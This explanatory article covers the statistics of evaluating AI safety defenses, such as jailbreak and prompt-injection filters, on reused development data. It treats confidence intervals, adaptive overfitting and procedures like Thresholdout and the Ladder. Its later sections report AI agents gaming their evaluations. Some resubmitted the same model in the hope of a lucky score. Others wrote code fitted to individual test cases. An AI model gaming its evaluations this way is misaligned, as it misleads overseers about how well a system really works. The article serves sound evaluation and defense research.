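# Statistical validity when AI safety defenses are evaluated on reused development data

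## What a defense evaluation estimates, and how data come to be reused

In AI safety, a defense is any measure meant to stop an AI system from producing harmful output or obeying hostile instructions. It can be a filter that screens requests before they reach the model, a fixed set of instructions placed before every conversation, or a change to the model's training. Developers test a defense by attacking it and counting the attacks that succeed, then use the count to infer how well the defense will work in use. This inference requires test attacks that played no part in developing the defense. But a team usually tries many versions against one small collection of attacks, keeps the version that does best, and is then tempted to report that version's score on the same attacks. That score tends to overstate the protection, by an amount that depends on the number of attacks and versions and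 on what the team looked at during development.

A defense evaluation mainly estimates two rates. Suppose a filter protects a chatbot. Testers send 100 requests for help with crimes, each using a trick such as role-play, and 10 of them get a harmful answer. The attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that get past the defense, is 10%. The testers also send 100 harmless requests, and the filter blocks four, so the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the defense blocks, is 4%. A filter that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends always measuring both rates, and finds that papers on defenses rarely do. The harmless requests also have to look dangerous, or the test is too easy. One of the paper's examples is a question about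 how to stab a balloon so that it pops.

The arithmetic from here on uses the same imaginary team. It has built 20 candidate filters and has 100 attack prompts for a pilot, a small experiment run during development to test the procedure or compare candidates. It also has a sealed set of 500 further prompts, which nobody who builds or chooses the filters has seen or received scores from. These sizes are realistic. Beyer and colleagues report that the commonly used public sets of harmful prompts contain 100 to 500 items, and they list papers that used only 40, 50, 100 or 159 of them.

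### The population behind the prompts

The team tests the filter on 100 prompts in the hope that they represent attacks the filter has not yet encountered. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), the usual starting point for later work on error bars in language-model evaluation, made this explicit by treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen "super-population". The test score then estimates the average score over that population, with an error that statistics can describe.

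*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, gives the two quantities separate names. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has the wider interval because it includes the uncertainty from which questions were selected, and NIST found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Either can be a legitimate target when evaluating a defense. Benchmark accuracy suits a team checking that last month's known attacks no longer work, while a team telling customers that a filter stops 95% of attacks is making a claim about generalized accuracy and has to specify which attacks the figure covers.

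Defense evaluations have no default population of attacks. Beyer and colleagues describe R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, an algorithm that searches for text that makes a model begin its reply with a fixed, compliant phrase. R2D2 held up fairly well against other attacks that target the same phrases, but it remained vulnerable to PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request in ordinary prose. A success rate measured on attacks that target fixed phrases would have been a fair estimate for that population but a poor guide to how R2D2 would perform against attacks like PAIR.

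Real attackers search for prompts that work rather than drawing them at random, a problem that sampling theory does not remove. Gal (2024), in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, concludes that a system's true risk under malicious use is unknown, and that attacking the system can only establish a lower bound because someone else may always try harder. A measured attack success rate is best read as the rate for the stated methods and level of effort.

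### How far off a finite sample can be

If the prompts are independent draws and the true attack success rate is p, the observed rate on n prompts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With p at 10%, that is 3 percentage points on the 100 pilot prompts and 1.3 points on the 500 sealed ones, so five times as many prompts cut the error by a little more than half. Repeated tries on the same prompts help less than new prompts because, in Miller's decomposition, they reduce only the part of the error that comes from randomness in the model's answers. The other part comes from which prompts are in the set, and only more prompts reduce it.

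The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve, and it is unreliable on small samples. If there are no successes, the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval has no width and wrongly suggests certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small evaluations with known true rates and found that nominal 95% intervals at n = 100 contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Their simulation spread the true rates evenly between 0 and 1, but good defenses have attack success rates near 0, where the intervals are less reliable. If a filter's true attack success rate is 2%, for example, 100 prompts will produce no successes about 13% of the time, and the interval will then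 contain only zero and miss the true rate.

The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids the approximation by working directly from the binomial distribution, the law that governs counts of successes in independent tries. Its upper end is the highest true rate at which a count as low as the observed one would still turn up 2.5% of the time, and its lower end mirrors this for counts as high as the observed one. For the example team it gives:

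| Attacks that succeed | Observed rate | 95% Clopper-Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 10% | 4.9% to 17.6% |
| 50 of 500 | 10% | 7.5% to 13.0% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 0 of 500 | 0% | 0% to 0.7% |

Bowyer and colleagues consider this interval wider than necessary and prefer the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one. For a safety claim, an interval that is too wide is probably better than one that is too narrow.

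When no attack succeeds, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the attack success rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. So 0 successes in 100 attempts supports the claim that the rate is below about 3%, and 0 in 500 supports the claim that it is below about 0.6%. The table's figures are slightly higher because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% on each side. A filter that stopped all 100 pilot attacks could still let through one attack in 40, which would mean many harmful answers from a service that receives thousands of hostile requests a day.

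In practice, few evaluators report any statistics. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which 16% did.

### Prompts that rise and fall together

All of this assumes that the prompts are independent, but attack prompts rarely are. Many sets consist of a few methods applied repeatedly, such as one role-play script with 10 different crimes slotted in and one encoding trick with 10 more. Attacks built by the same method form an attack family, and their outcomes tend to be correlated. A filter will probably stop most of the 10 role-play prompts or miss most of them, depending on whether it recognizes the script.

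Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. With m prompts per family and a correlation r between outcomes within a family, the variance of the observed rate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. This factor is 1 when r = 0, so grouping does not affect the variance, and m when r = 1, so each family counts as a single observation. If the team's 100 pilot prompts come from 10 families of 10 and r = 0.3, the factor is 3.7. The standard error then rises from 3 percentage points to 5.8, and the 100 prompts carry about as much information as 27 independent ones.

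Published measurements of r come from capability tests and vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated r at about 0.74 for school mathematics problems generated from shared templates and about 0.04 for programming tasks drawn from the same software repository. In the mathematics case, the standard deviation of scores on 100 problems rose from 2.7 percentage points with 100 templates to 9.2 with 10. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the grouping, contained the true score about half the time. The plain formula understated the increase by 13 to 21% because Qiu sampled without replacement from small pools of templates. Once the formula was adjusted for this, its prediction was nearly exact. Miller found a milder effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, where standard errors that allow for the grouping were three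 times the naive ones. Until someone measures r for attack templates, its value is a guess, but attacks that insert different crimes into a fixed script look much more like the mathematics problems than the programming tasks.

The effect is largest for the rule of three. If zero of 100 attacks succeed but the prompts carry only as much information as 27 independent ones, the upper bound rises from 3% to roughly 11%. At r = 1, where each of the 10 families counts as one prompt, it is 26%. The team cannot estimate r from such a result, because every outcome is the same. It needs an estimate from elsewhere, for instance from earlier filters that failed more often. Qiu similarly argues that tests with very few sources cannot provide information about the spread between sources, so that information must come from an earlier experiment.

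### What the error bars leave out

An interval around 10% accounts only for sampling error. Beyer and colleagues examined safety evaluations from the dataset to the final judgment and found other noise at each stage, some of it larger than the sampling error. They ran the same GCG attack on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and varied details that competent researchers might choose differently, such as the chat template or the numerical precision of the model's weights. The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%.

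Grading is another source of error. Because human graders are expensive, most studies use another language model, called a judge, to decide whether each answer was harmful. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on about 5.3 million responses and found that for some attacks the success rates differed by up to 25 percentage points. They also reworked a published comparison of two 2024 models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 313 harmful prompts. With automated grading, o1 resisted 87.5% of the attacks and Claude 78.9%. If the models were equally resistant, a difference that large would arise by chance about four times in a thousand. With human grading the figures were 92% and 90%, which is not evidence of a difference. Testing more prompts would not have fixed the problem, because the judge overstated Claude's failures more than o1's.

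Definitions of an attempt differ too. Some attacks get one try per prompt and others get hundreds, which gives the judge more chances to flag a safe answer by mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers and its mistakes are independent, an attack with 250 tries will be scored as successful against a perfect defense 92% of the time.

Beyer and colleagues concede that small datasets can be justified. Attacks take a lot of compute, smaller experiments let researchers move faster, and one well-known paper needed only 50 prompts to show that attacks adapted to a model succeed very often. That seems right, but the argument supports small datasets better for showing that an attack works than for showing that a defense does. If all 50 attacks succeed, the true success rate is above about 94%, which is enough to show that the attack is effective. But the true rate could still be as high as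 about 6% if all 50 fail, and that may be a serious weakness in the defense.

### Three jobs for one dataset

A set of attack prompts can help a team build a defense, choose among several, or estimate how well the chosen one performs. Machine learning researchers have long kept separate data for these tasks. Gal illustrates this with an imagined contest for safe cooking assistants. Entrants develop their systems on public questions, a private set ranks them during the contest, and a second private set measures the final entries. The second private set is needed because entrants can overfit to the ranking set without reading its questions, just by learning whether each new version did better than the last. A sealed set therefore has to withhold its scores as well as its prompts. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, a program that NIST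 announced in July 2026 takes a similar approach to AI models in general, testing them on data that their developers cannot access.

Development and test data can overlap even when they are kept in separate files. In Gal's contest, the organizers might use different cuisines for the development and test questions so that near-copies do not appear in both. Qiu at first split templates at random within each difficulty level, then found that most of the original questions behind the pilot templates also appeared in the held-out set at another level. The example team would have the same problem if a role-play script appeared with 10 crimes in the pilot and 50 others in the sealed set.

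Everything that could influence how a defense was built, tuned or chosen is development data, whatever its file name. Exposure refers to the routes by which evaluation material or its results exert that influence, and most of them look like ordinary careful work. For example, a developer reads the pilot attacks that got past a filter, notices that several pose as fiction, and adds a line about fiction to the filter's instructions. The new line may well make the filter better, but part of the improvement on those prompts comes from writing the line to fit them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, acknowledges that evaluators sometimes need to refine prompts and scoring rubrics over several rounds. It recommends that they record each change, the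 reason for it and its effect on the results. The guidance does not cover safeguard testing, so its advice applies to defenses only by analogy.

Choosing a cutoff is a less obvious way to reuse data. Many filters give each request a suspicion score and block those above a cutoff. If the team adjusts the cutoff on the pilot results until the rates of missed attacks and wrongly blocked requests both look acceptable, the cutoff may end up just below the scores of three difficult attacks. Those three then count as stopped, but new attacks of the same kind will score on both sides of the cutoff.

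A team may also drop hard cases after seeing the results. Suppose 12 of the 100 pilot attacks beat the best filter, and the team inspects those 12 and drops eight as ambiguous requests that no reasonable person would call harmful. The attack success rate falls from 12% to 4 of 92, or 4.3%. The team may be right about all eight; Beyer and colleagues found ambiguous items even in AdvBench, one of the standard sets, including questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. But the team did not check the 88 blocked prompts for the same fault. If it had written down a rule and applied it to all 100 prompts before running any filter, the rule would have removed some successes and some failures.

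A team may be tempted to use the pilot data to choose the grader too. If it tries two judges on the pilot and keeps the one whose verdicts seem more sensible, the pilot results have helped decide what counts as a success. Judges can disagree by 25 points, so this choice may matter more than the choice of filter. Arawjo observes that evaluation tools built on such judges rarely separate the data used to align a judge with human opinion from the data used to check that it agrees.

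Even a team that avoided all of these could no longer get an unbiased estimate of its chosen filter's performance from the pilot once it had picked that filter by its pilot score. The highest score among 20 filters is usually due partly to luck, so it tends to overstate how well that filter works (the winner's curse). If the team bases its next batch of filters on these results and tests them on the same 100 prompts, this adaptive reuse can compound the bias.

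## What happens when new defenses are built from earlier results on the same data

Suppose the example team scores its 20 filters on the 100 pilot prompts, then uses the results to build a 21st. The first 20 existed before anyone saw a score, so the pilot was a fair test of each one taken alone. The 21st depends partly on the pilot prompts, because the team would have built a different filter after seeing results from a different 100.

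Choosing among fixed candidates is the easier problem and has a simple statistical correction. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages, implies that a fixed filter's observed rate on n independent prompts differs from its true rate by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−2nt²). For k fixed filters, the probability that at least one differs by that much is at most k times this bound. With 20 filters and 100 prompts, all the observed rates are within about 18 percentage points of the true rates with 95% probability. This margin is crude, but it grows slowly with the number of filters, reaching about 22 points for 400.

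Correcting for 21 tests is not enough, because the team used the first 20 results to build the 21st filter. Suppose the team had noted only whether each of the 20 filters beat its current one. Twenty yes-or-no results can come out in about a million ways (2²⁰), and each could have led to a different 21st filter. A valid correction has to cover every filter the team might have built, which widens the margin to 30 points. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show more generally that feedback that fits in b bits can multiply the probability of a misleading result by up to 2ᵇ. Exact scores contain more bits than yes-or-no results, and the failed prompts themselves contain even more.

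### A high score from pure noise

Dwork and colleagues also simulated how large an error an ordinary routine can produce. Their analyst has 20,000 data points, half for training and half in a holdout set kept aside for checking. Each point has 10,000 random numbers as attributes and a label set by a coin flip. The attributes carry no information about the label, so no classifier can be right more than 50% of the time on new data.

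The analyst measures each attribute's correlation with the label in the training half and again in the holdout half. She keeps an attribute only if the two correlations have the same sign and both exceed 0.01 in size, which is one standard deviation of chance variation. About 500 of the 10,000 attributes will pass by luck, even though requiring correlations to replicate looks like good practice. Her classifier multiplies each selected attribute by the sign of its correlation, adds the results, and predicts the label from the sign of the total. With 500 attributes, it correctly labels more than 63% of the holdout set.

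The 63% accuracy comes from adding up many small chance correlations. An attribute that passes has an average holdout correlation of about 0.015, which alone would raise accuracy by less than one percentage point. Over 500 attributes, these correlations shift the total by about 7.6 toward the right label, while random variation in the total has a standard deviation of about 22, the square root of 500. A shift of about a third of a standard deviation gives the total the right sign 63% of the time.

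Correcting for the number of tests would not have accounted for the analyst's error. She examined 10,000 attributes and one classifier. A standard correction for 10,001 tests widens the margin of error on 10,000 holdout points from about 1 percentage point to about 2.3, but the actual error was 13 points. Dwork and colleagues add that cross-validation and the bootstrap, two common ways of reusing a dataset, do not solve the problem either, because the analyst would still select attributes and evaluate the classifier on the same data.

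The same thing can happen to the example team. Suppose it has two filters, A and B, that each miss 10 of the 100 pilot attacks, with no overlap, so they disagree on 20. The team writes 20 arbitrary rules for choosing which filter handles a request, such as whether the request has an odd number of letters. Each rule picks the wrong filter for about half of the disputed prompts, so its true attack success rate is 10%, the same as A or B alone. The luckiest of the 20 rules will miss only about six pilot attacks, an example of the winner's curse with fixed candidates.

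The team can get an even lower score from all 20 results by reversing the rules that missed more than 10 attacks and letting all 20 vote on each prompt. The combined rule misses about four pilot attacks on average. With 100 arbitrary rules, the luckiest single rule misses four or five, and the vote misses fewer than one. On new attacks of the same kind, all of these single and combined rules let through 10%.

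When a team makes dozens of small changes to a filter's instructions and keeps every change that raised the pilot score, part of the accumulated gain is luck. In that respect, the process is similar to routing requests by counting letters, although no team would do that.

### How much data adaptive questions need

The theory treats each look at the data as a question about an average, such as the attack success rate of one filter. If someone fixes all k questions in advance, the sample size needed to answer them all to within t grows in proportion to log k / t². *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), a companion paper by the same six researchers, analyzes the case where each question may depend on earlier answers. If those answers are plain averages over the sample, as in almost every real evaluation, the required sample size can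 grow in proportion to k. One adaptive step, like the one in the vote among 100 arbitrary rules, is enough to cause this growth.

Adding a little random noise to each answer reduces the required sample size to roughly the square root of k, because the noise hides chance patterns in the sample that an analyst would otherwise accumulate. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) relies on a proof by Thomas Steinke and Jonathan Ullman that no method can do better in general. The 2015 paper does contain a method whose required sample size grows only with a power of log k, but the sample must also grow with the number of attributes in the data, and the computing time grows exponentially with that number.

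Going from 100 questions to 10,000 doubles the sample needed if the questions are fixed in advance. If the questions are adaptive, the sample must be 10 times larger when the answers contain noise and up to 100 times larger when they are plain averages.

These worst-case results hold even against an analyst who is trying to overfit. They establish what a score can guarantee when nobody knows how the candidates were developed. A team that reacts to its results only in limited ways may do much better, and for years the evidence suggested that most developers did.

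### The reassuring record on older benchmarks

Kaggle, a company that runs prediction contests, keeps separate private sets for ranking and for final scores, as in Gal's imagined contest. In 2015, Dwork and colleagues wrote that comparing the two sets of scores often revealed significant overfitting to the ranking set. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) covered more than 100 Kaggle competitions. According to Allouah and Duchi, it found little evidence of severe overfitting from ordinary use of the leaderboard. The two accounts are compatible if some contests had severe overfitting and most did not.

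Recht and colleagues (2019) took a different approach in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected new test images for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that researchers had consulted for years while developing new models, and scored existing models on the new images. According to Allouah and Duchi, absolute accuracy shifted but the progress from one model to the next largely remained. Adaptive reuse does not easily explain this pattern. If years of feedback had inflated the scores, the later models should have lost the most accuracy on the new images, and much of the apparent progress should have disappeared.

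Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt offered one explanation in 2015, observing that researchers mostly respond to convincing improvements over the best earlier result. Most submissions set no record, so researchers learn nothing about the test set from them. Blum and Hardt's Ladder procedure makes this habit a rule. Other researchers have pointed out that competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so trying many of them causes less overfitting to the test set than their number suggests.

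Both 2019 studies were reassuring, but applying their findings to defenses takes some care. They covered public contests and image classifiers, where a single score usually decided which entry was best. The example team has 100 prompts, may read every failure, and is looking at several measures at once.

### More than one way to be best

A filter's developers care about its attack success rate, false refusal rate and cost, and they may weigh these differently for a children's tutor than for a research assistant. Allouah and Duchi studied record-only feedback with many such weightings in September 2026. The protection it gives weakens in this case because more submissions count as records.

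The numbers in the paper's example can be read as error rates of three filters submitted in turn. The first has an attack success rate of 10% and a false refusal rate of 90%, the second has 40% for both, and the third has 90% and 10%. If the two rates are weighted equally, the filters average 50%, 40% and 50%, so after the first, only the second sets a record for lowest error. For a user who cares only about false refusals, the third filter also sets a record. Each additional record reveals information about the test set that a single ranking would not.

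The resulting theorem concerns how large a test set must be to track the best score so far, under any weighting of the criteria, as developers submit k models in turn. If the number of criteria is fixed, the required size still grows only with log k. But the extra test data needed because of adaptive reuse grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the square root of k when the number of criteria is a constant multiple of log k. This holds even if the leaderboard reveals only which model is approximately best.

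Allouah and Duchi then attacked archived results from four language-model benchmarks, using a method like the letter-counting rules above. They picked two models that tended to get different questions wrong and generated thousands of random rules for choosing which model answers each question. They submitted the rules, then combined the useful ones by majority vote into a final entry. With "Pareto" feedback, the attacker saw a rule's score on every task unless an earlier entry was at least as good on all tasks and better on at least one. With single-score feedback, the attacker saw only new records in the overall average. A false winner is a final entry that beats all the genuine models on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

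| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused questions | Rules revealed, Pareto / single score | False winners, Pareto / single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 1,018 / 2.2 | 93% / 56% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 529 / 2.3 | 88% / 76% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 12,964 / 0.008 | 99% / 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 1,787 / 1.8 | 100% / 61% |

The figures are averages or shares over 250 random splits of the questions. Across the four benchmarks, the attack produced a false winner 95% of the time with Pareto feedback and 49% with a single score, and the final entry never came first on the held-out questions. Much of the difference comes from how many rules each kind of feedback revealed. On HELM Lite, a single score almost never revealed any rules the attacker could use, while Pareto feedback revealed nearly 13,000.

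Of the four benchmarks, LiveBench is probably the most similar to a defense pilot. It had by far the fewest reused questions, and the attacker made only 2,048 submissions, compared with 32,768 on each of the others, yet it had the highest rate of false winners under a single score. This is consistent with the theory that a small test set offers little protection even when feedback is sparse, but it is only weak evidence because the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

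The attack is artificial, and Allouah and Duchi say they do not know how often ordinary development runs into the problem. The exponential growth needs arbitrary mixtures of many criteria, and defenses are usually judged on only a few. Attack success, false refusals and cost make three, which is far from the worst case, and a team that compares filters on one criterion at a time is safer still. If only improvements of at least five percentage points count, there can be at most 21 records on a single score from 0 to 100%, including the first, and at most 61 on three such scores compared separately.

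A team can add criteria without noticing, though. If the example team breaks down its attack success rate by attack family, it has 10 rates instead of one. Adding false refusals and cost makes 12 criteria, more than any of the four benchmarks has. The breakdown is useful for finding weaknesses, but each family's rate is based on only 10 prompts, so a team that keeps a filter because it did best on encoding tricks has very little evidence for that choice.

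### Agents that search for defenses

People propose defenses slowly, which has probably limited the damage from reusing development data, but AI agents can propose hundreds. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent that, with little human involvement, further trains a model to reduce safety failures such as sycophancy and some jailbreaks. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship program, describes a larger search of this kind and reports what carried over to new tests.

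The study covered ten failures, including jailbreaks and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material a model reads). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes and sent the trained model to a separate evaluator, which returned scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents posted these scores to a shared leaderboard and read one another's results before proposing again, so the study's design reused the benchmarks adaptively. The evaluator scored 152 methods against jailbreaks and 151 against prompt injection, on benchmarks that averaged about 200 test examples.

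The best methods closed 67% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score for jailbreaks, and 79% for prompt injection. These are development scores, because the agents were optimizing for the same benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also point out that the best of roughly 150 noisy scores is biased upward.

For each failure, the researchers kept one more benchmark under a separate user account, where the agents couldn't access it. The jailbreak agents optimized against nonsense suffixes, role-play and reworded requests, while the held-out benchmark used a different family of jailbreaks and a different kind of grader. The prompt-injection agents trained on text tasks, and the held-out test had the model use tools. Some of the other held-out tests were closer to the training target. For power seeking, for example, the researchers held out some games from a benchmark and had the agents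 optimize on others.

On all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. If the methods had no effect beyond the optimized benchmarks, this result would happen about once in a thousand tries, so some improvement carried over. However, a method could lose most of its measured gain and still beat the untrained model. Optimizing a variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered, because agents that optimized only one did not find methods that generalized.

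Chen and colleagues chose a method for the remaining tests by picking whichever of the leading methods did best on the held-out benchmark. They acknowledge that this made the benchmark a validation set, and they relied instead on Petri, an automated audit in which another model generates adversarial conversations, because they had not used it to select anything. In that audit, the chosen methods beat the untrained model on almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also kept their gains on larger models, but that comparison used the benchmark they had been partly selected on, so it is weaker evidence than the audit.

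Some agents also deliberately exploited chance. The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those were attempts to resubmit the same model, hoping for a luckier score. One agent called it "a lottery on a fixed-quality model." No flagged method became a reported result, though one lucky resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard.

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, also published in August, Gallego (2026) found more trouble in a similar kind of search. Three leading models wrote programs for graphics processors, and a loop kept each new version only if it ran faster than the last on a fixed set of test configurations. Nobody asked the models to game the test. Of 53 programs that beat their starting point on the measured configurations, 16 (30%) failed to transfer to a configuration the loop had never measured. Two of the 16 were harmless cases in which the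 hardware left no room for a speedup, but most of the others had code fitted to the test. One program had a fast path for the single setting that all the measured configurations shared. It ran eight times faster than the original with that setting and 10% slower with another.

Twelve of the 53 programs were slower than their starting point on the held-out configuration or gave wrong answers, so they would have failed even the low bar of the Anthropic study. The difference may come from what each search could produce. Chen and colleagues' agents had to submit a trained model, and they never saw a test example. Gallego's models wrote code, which can contain an explicit branch for each test case. The central condition in his mathematical analysis is whether programs can recognize individual test cases. If they can, k bits of feedback on N cases can inflate a score by order √(k/N), the same rate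 as in the vote among arbitrary rules. A filter built from written rules and pattern matches is closer to Gallego's programs than to a retrained model. It can block a pilot attack by recognizing one of its phrases, and the rule will appear to work until an attacker rewords the request.

The held-out configuration did not always help, either. Three of Gallego's task descriptions disclosed it by mistake, and in four cases a model wrote a dedicated branch for it. Those programs passed the held-out test and count as successes in his figures, so 30% understates the problem. When he removed the disclosure and reran the searches, all four branches disappeared. A sentence describing the held-out configuration had been enough for the models to write code specific to it, though they had never seen a score from it.

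## Procedures that allow one test set to be used repeatedly

A team that wants to test many versions of a defense on the same data has to control everything its developers learn from each test. Several procedures that do this have been proven statistically valid. They return very little information after each test, sometimes only a yes or no, and widen the margin of error to cover every defense the developers could have built in response.

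Suppose the example team decides to reuse its 500 sealed prompts. A colleague keeps the prompts, runs each new filter on them, and tells the team only whether the filter beat the best one so far. The set is no longer sealed after the first answer, but the answers reveal only a limited amount about it. Three yes-or-no answers can form at most eight sequences, and each sequence leads to one particular fourth filter if the pilot prompts and the developers' own ideas stay fixed. The hidden prompts affect only which of these eight filters the team builds, so a margin wide enough for eight filters fixed in advance is also wide enough for the fourth filter.

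The argument works only if developers learn nothing about the test set except the answers. A developer who sees even one prompt could build a filter that isn't one of the eight. The team also has to limit the number of answers in advance, because otherwise nobody can count the possible histories.

Fewer histories of answers are possible when most answers are the same. Dwork and colleagues use this in SparseValidate, a procedure that lets an analyst ask any yes-or-no question about the hidden data, such as whether a filter's attack success rate there is above 10%, and stops after a fixed number of yeses. If the limit is two, 19 questions have 191 possible histories instead of 524,288. With 500 prompts, that reduces the margin for the 20th filter from 13.0 percentage points to 9.5.

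### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues' main procedure, Thresholdout, returns scores. It needs a training set that the analyst can read freely, a holdout set that she cannot see, a threshold, a noise level and a budget. For each candidate she submits, it does the following:

1. If the budget is zero, it stops.
2. It computes the candidate's average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
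3. If the two averages differ by less than the threshold, after adding random noise to the comparison, it returns the training score unchanged.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score plus random noise and takes one off the budget.

The example team could use its 100 pilot prompts as the training set and the other 500 as the holdout, with a threshold of four points. If a filter misses 4% of the pilot attacks and 6% of the holdout attacks, the procedure returns 4%, and the team learns only that the two sets roughly agree. If it misses 12% of the holdout attacks instead, the procedure returns a number near 12%, and the team uses one unit of its budget.

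Without the noise, a developer could submit slight variants of one filter and find exactly where the answer switches, which would reveal the holdout score much more precisely than the threshold suggests. The noise follows the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. It gives the procedure differential privacy, which researchers first developed for confidential data. Differential privacy means that replacing any single item in the holdout set barely changes the probability of any answer. An analyst who can learn almost nothing about individual items cannot fit a candidate to them. Each holdout score that the procedure releases weakens this protection a little, so the budget limits how many it can release. Answers that repeat the training score do not use up the budget, and a large enough holdout set can support an enormous number of them.

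The proof requires far more data than any attack set contains. With 20 candidates, a budget of one, a tolerance of 10 percentage points and a 5% chance of error, the constants in the proof give a minimum of about 1.1 million holdout items. If the 20 candidates were fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality would require 334 items for the same tolerance and chance of error.

Dwork and colleagues did not intend those constants for direct use. In their simulation with coin-flip labels, they used 10,000 holdout points, settings below what the proof requires, and Gaussian noise instead of Laplace noise. The ordinary holdout had reported 63% accuracy for a classifier that was no better than guessing. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about four percentage points of the truth, which was the size of the threshold. When they gave 20 of the 10,000 attributes a weak but real link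 to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. Thresholdout can evidently work with much less data than the proof requires, but a team that uses so little data is relying on the simulation, without the proof's guarantee.

A small training set causes a different problem, because chance differences between scores can use up the budget. Suppose a filter lets through 10% of attacks in general, and nobody has tuned it to either set of prompts. Its scores on 100 pilot prompts and 500 holdout prompts will still differ by more than four percentage points about a fifth of the time, and each such difference uses up budget. Dwork and colleagues describe a one-sided version that reacts only when the training score looks too good, which would halve this loss. But a team with a budget of two or three could still use it all on filters that were not overfitted.

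### The Ladder with one-bit answers

Blum and Hardt's Ladder, a procedure for public leaderboards, releases a rounded score only when a submission clearly improves on the best so far. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, June 2026) describes a version that releases no score. It starts with limits on the number of submissions and the number of improvements, and it stores the lowest error so far on the hidden set. If a submission has a lower error, the procedure stores the new value and returns "improved". Otherwise it returns "not improved". It stops when it reaches either limit and outputs the best model and the list of answers.

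The first submission always counts as an improvement, because it has nothing to beat. With a limit of 50 submissions, the other six improvements that lead to a seventh-record model can fall among the remaining 49 submissions in about 14 million ways. The margin of error for each record is

√(ln(2N/d) / (2n)),

where N is the number of possible histories, n is the number of hidden items and d is that record's share of the total error probability. This is Hoeffding's inequality, solved for the margin and applied to N models at once. Bertran and colleagues allowed seven improvements and divided a 5% error probability equally among them, so d is about 0.7%.

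| Hidden items | Margin at the first improvement | Margin at the seventh improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.4 points | 4.7 points |
| 500 | 7.5 points | 14.9 points |

Because N enters through a logarithm, 14 million histories only double the margin. Having a tenth of the data triples it.

Hoeffding's inequality gives looser limits than necessary when rates are close to zero, as attack success rates should be. Bertran and colleagues also give a tighter form based on the binomial distribution. If the example team's best filter lets through 20 of 500 hidden attacks, or 4%, the tighter form gives an upper limit on its true rate of 7.6% if it was the first improvement and 12.6% if it was the seventh. For a single filter fixed in advance, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit would be about 6.1%.

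An answer of "improved" can still be due to luck, since stopping one more attack is enough to produce it. The guarantee applies to each record's score, and it shows real progress only when the intervals for two records do not overlap. With 500 prompts, the intervals for a drop from 10% to 4% would overlap even at the second improvement.

Bertran and colleagues tested the procedure with research agents running on Claude Opus, on eight datasets that ranged from census records to image recognition and language modeling. Each agent repeatedly edited a training program and submitted the resulting model. On all eight datasets, agents that received one-bit answers ended with models that did at least as well on unseen data as the models from agents that received full scores. On the five classification tasks, accuracy on the hidden set and on unseen data differed by at most 1.9 points, always within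 the margin. But the hidden sets for those five tasks had 5,000 to 50,000 items, and one-bit answers based on 100 attack prompts would be much noisier.

### Can the strategy fit in a short prompt?

The same researchers also limited the information that a search could pass on. They wanted to explain why heavy reuse of benchmarks has done so little harm, and suspected that most successful strategies can be described briefly. One agent searched with full validation scores. Another compressed the strategy behind each improvement into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a fresh agent rebuilt the model from that prompt and the training data, with no access to the validation set. In 38 of 41 cases, the rebuilt model's validation result was better than the original's or at most 5% worse in relative terms. Agents given a blank prompt reached only about the level of the search's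 first attempt, so the short prompts did contain the information needed for the improvements.

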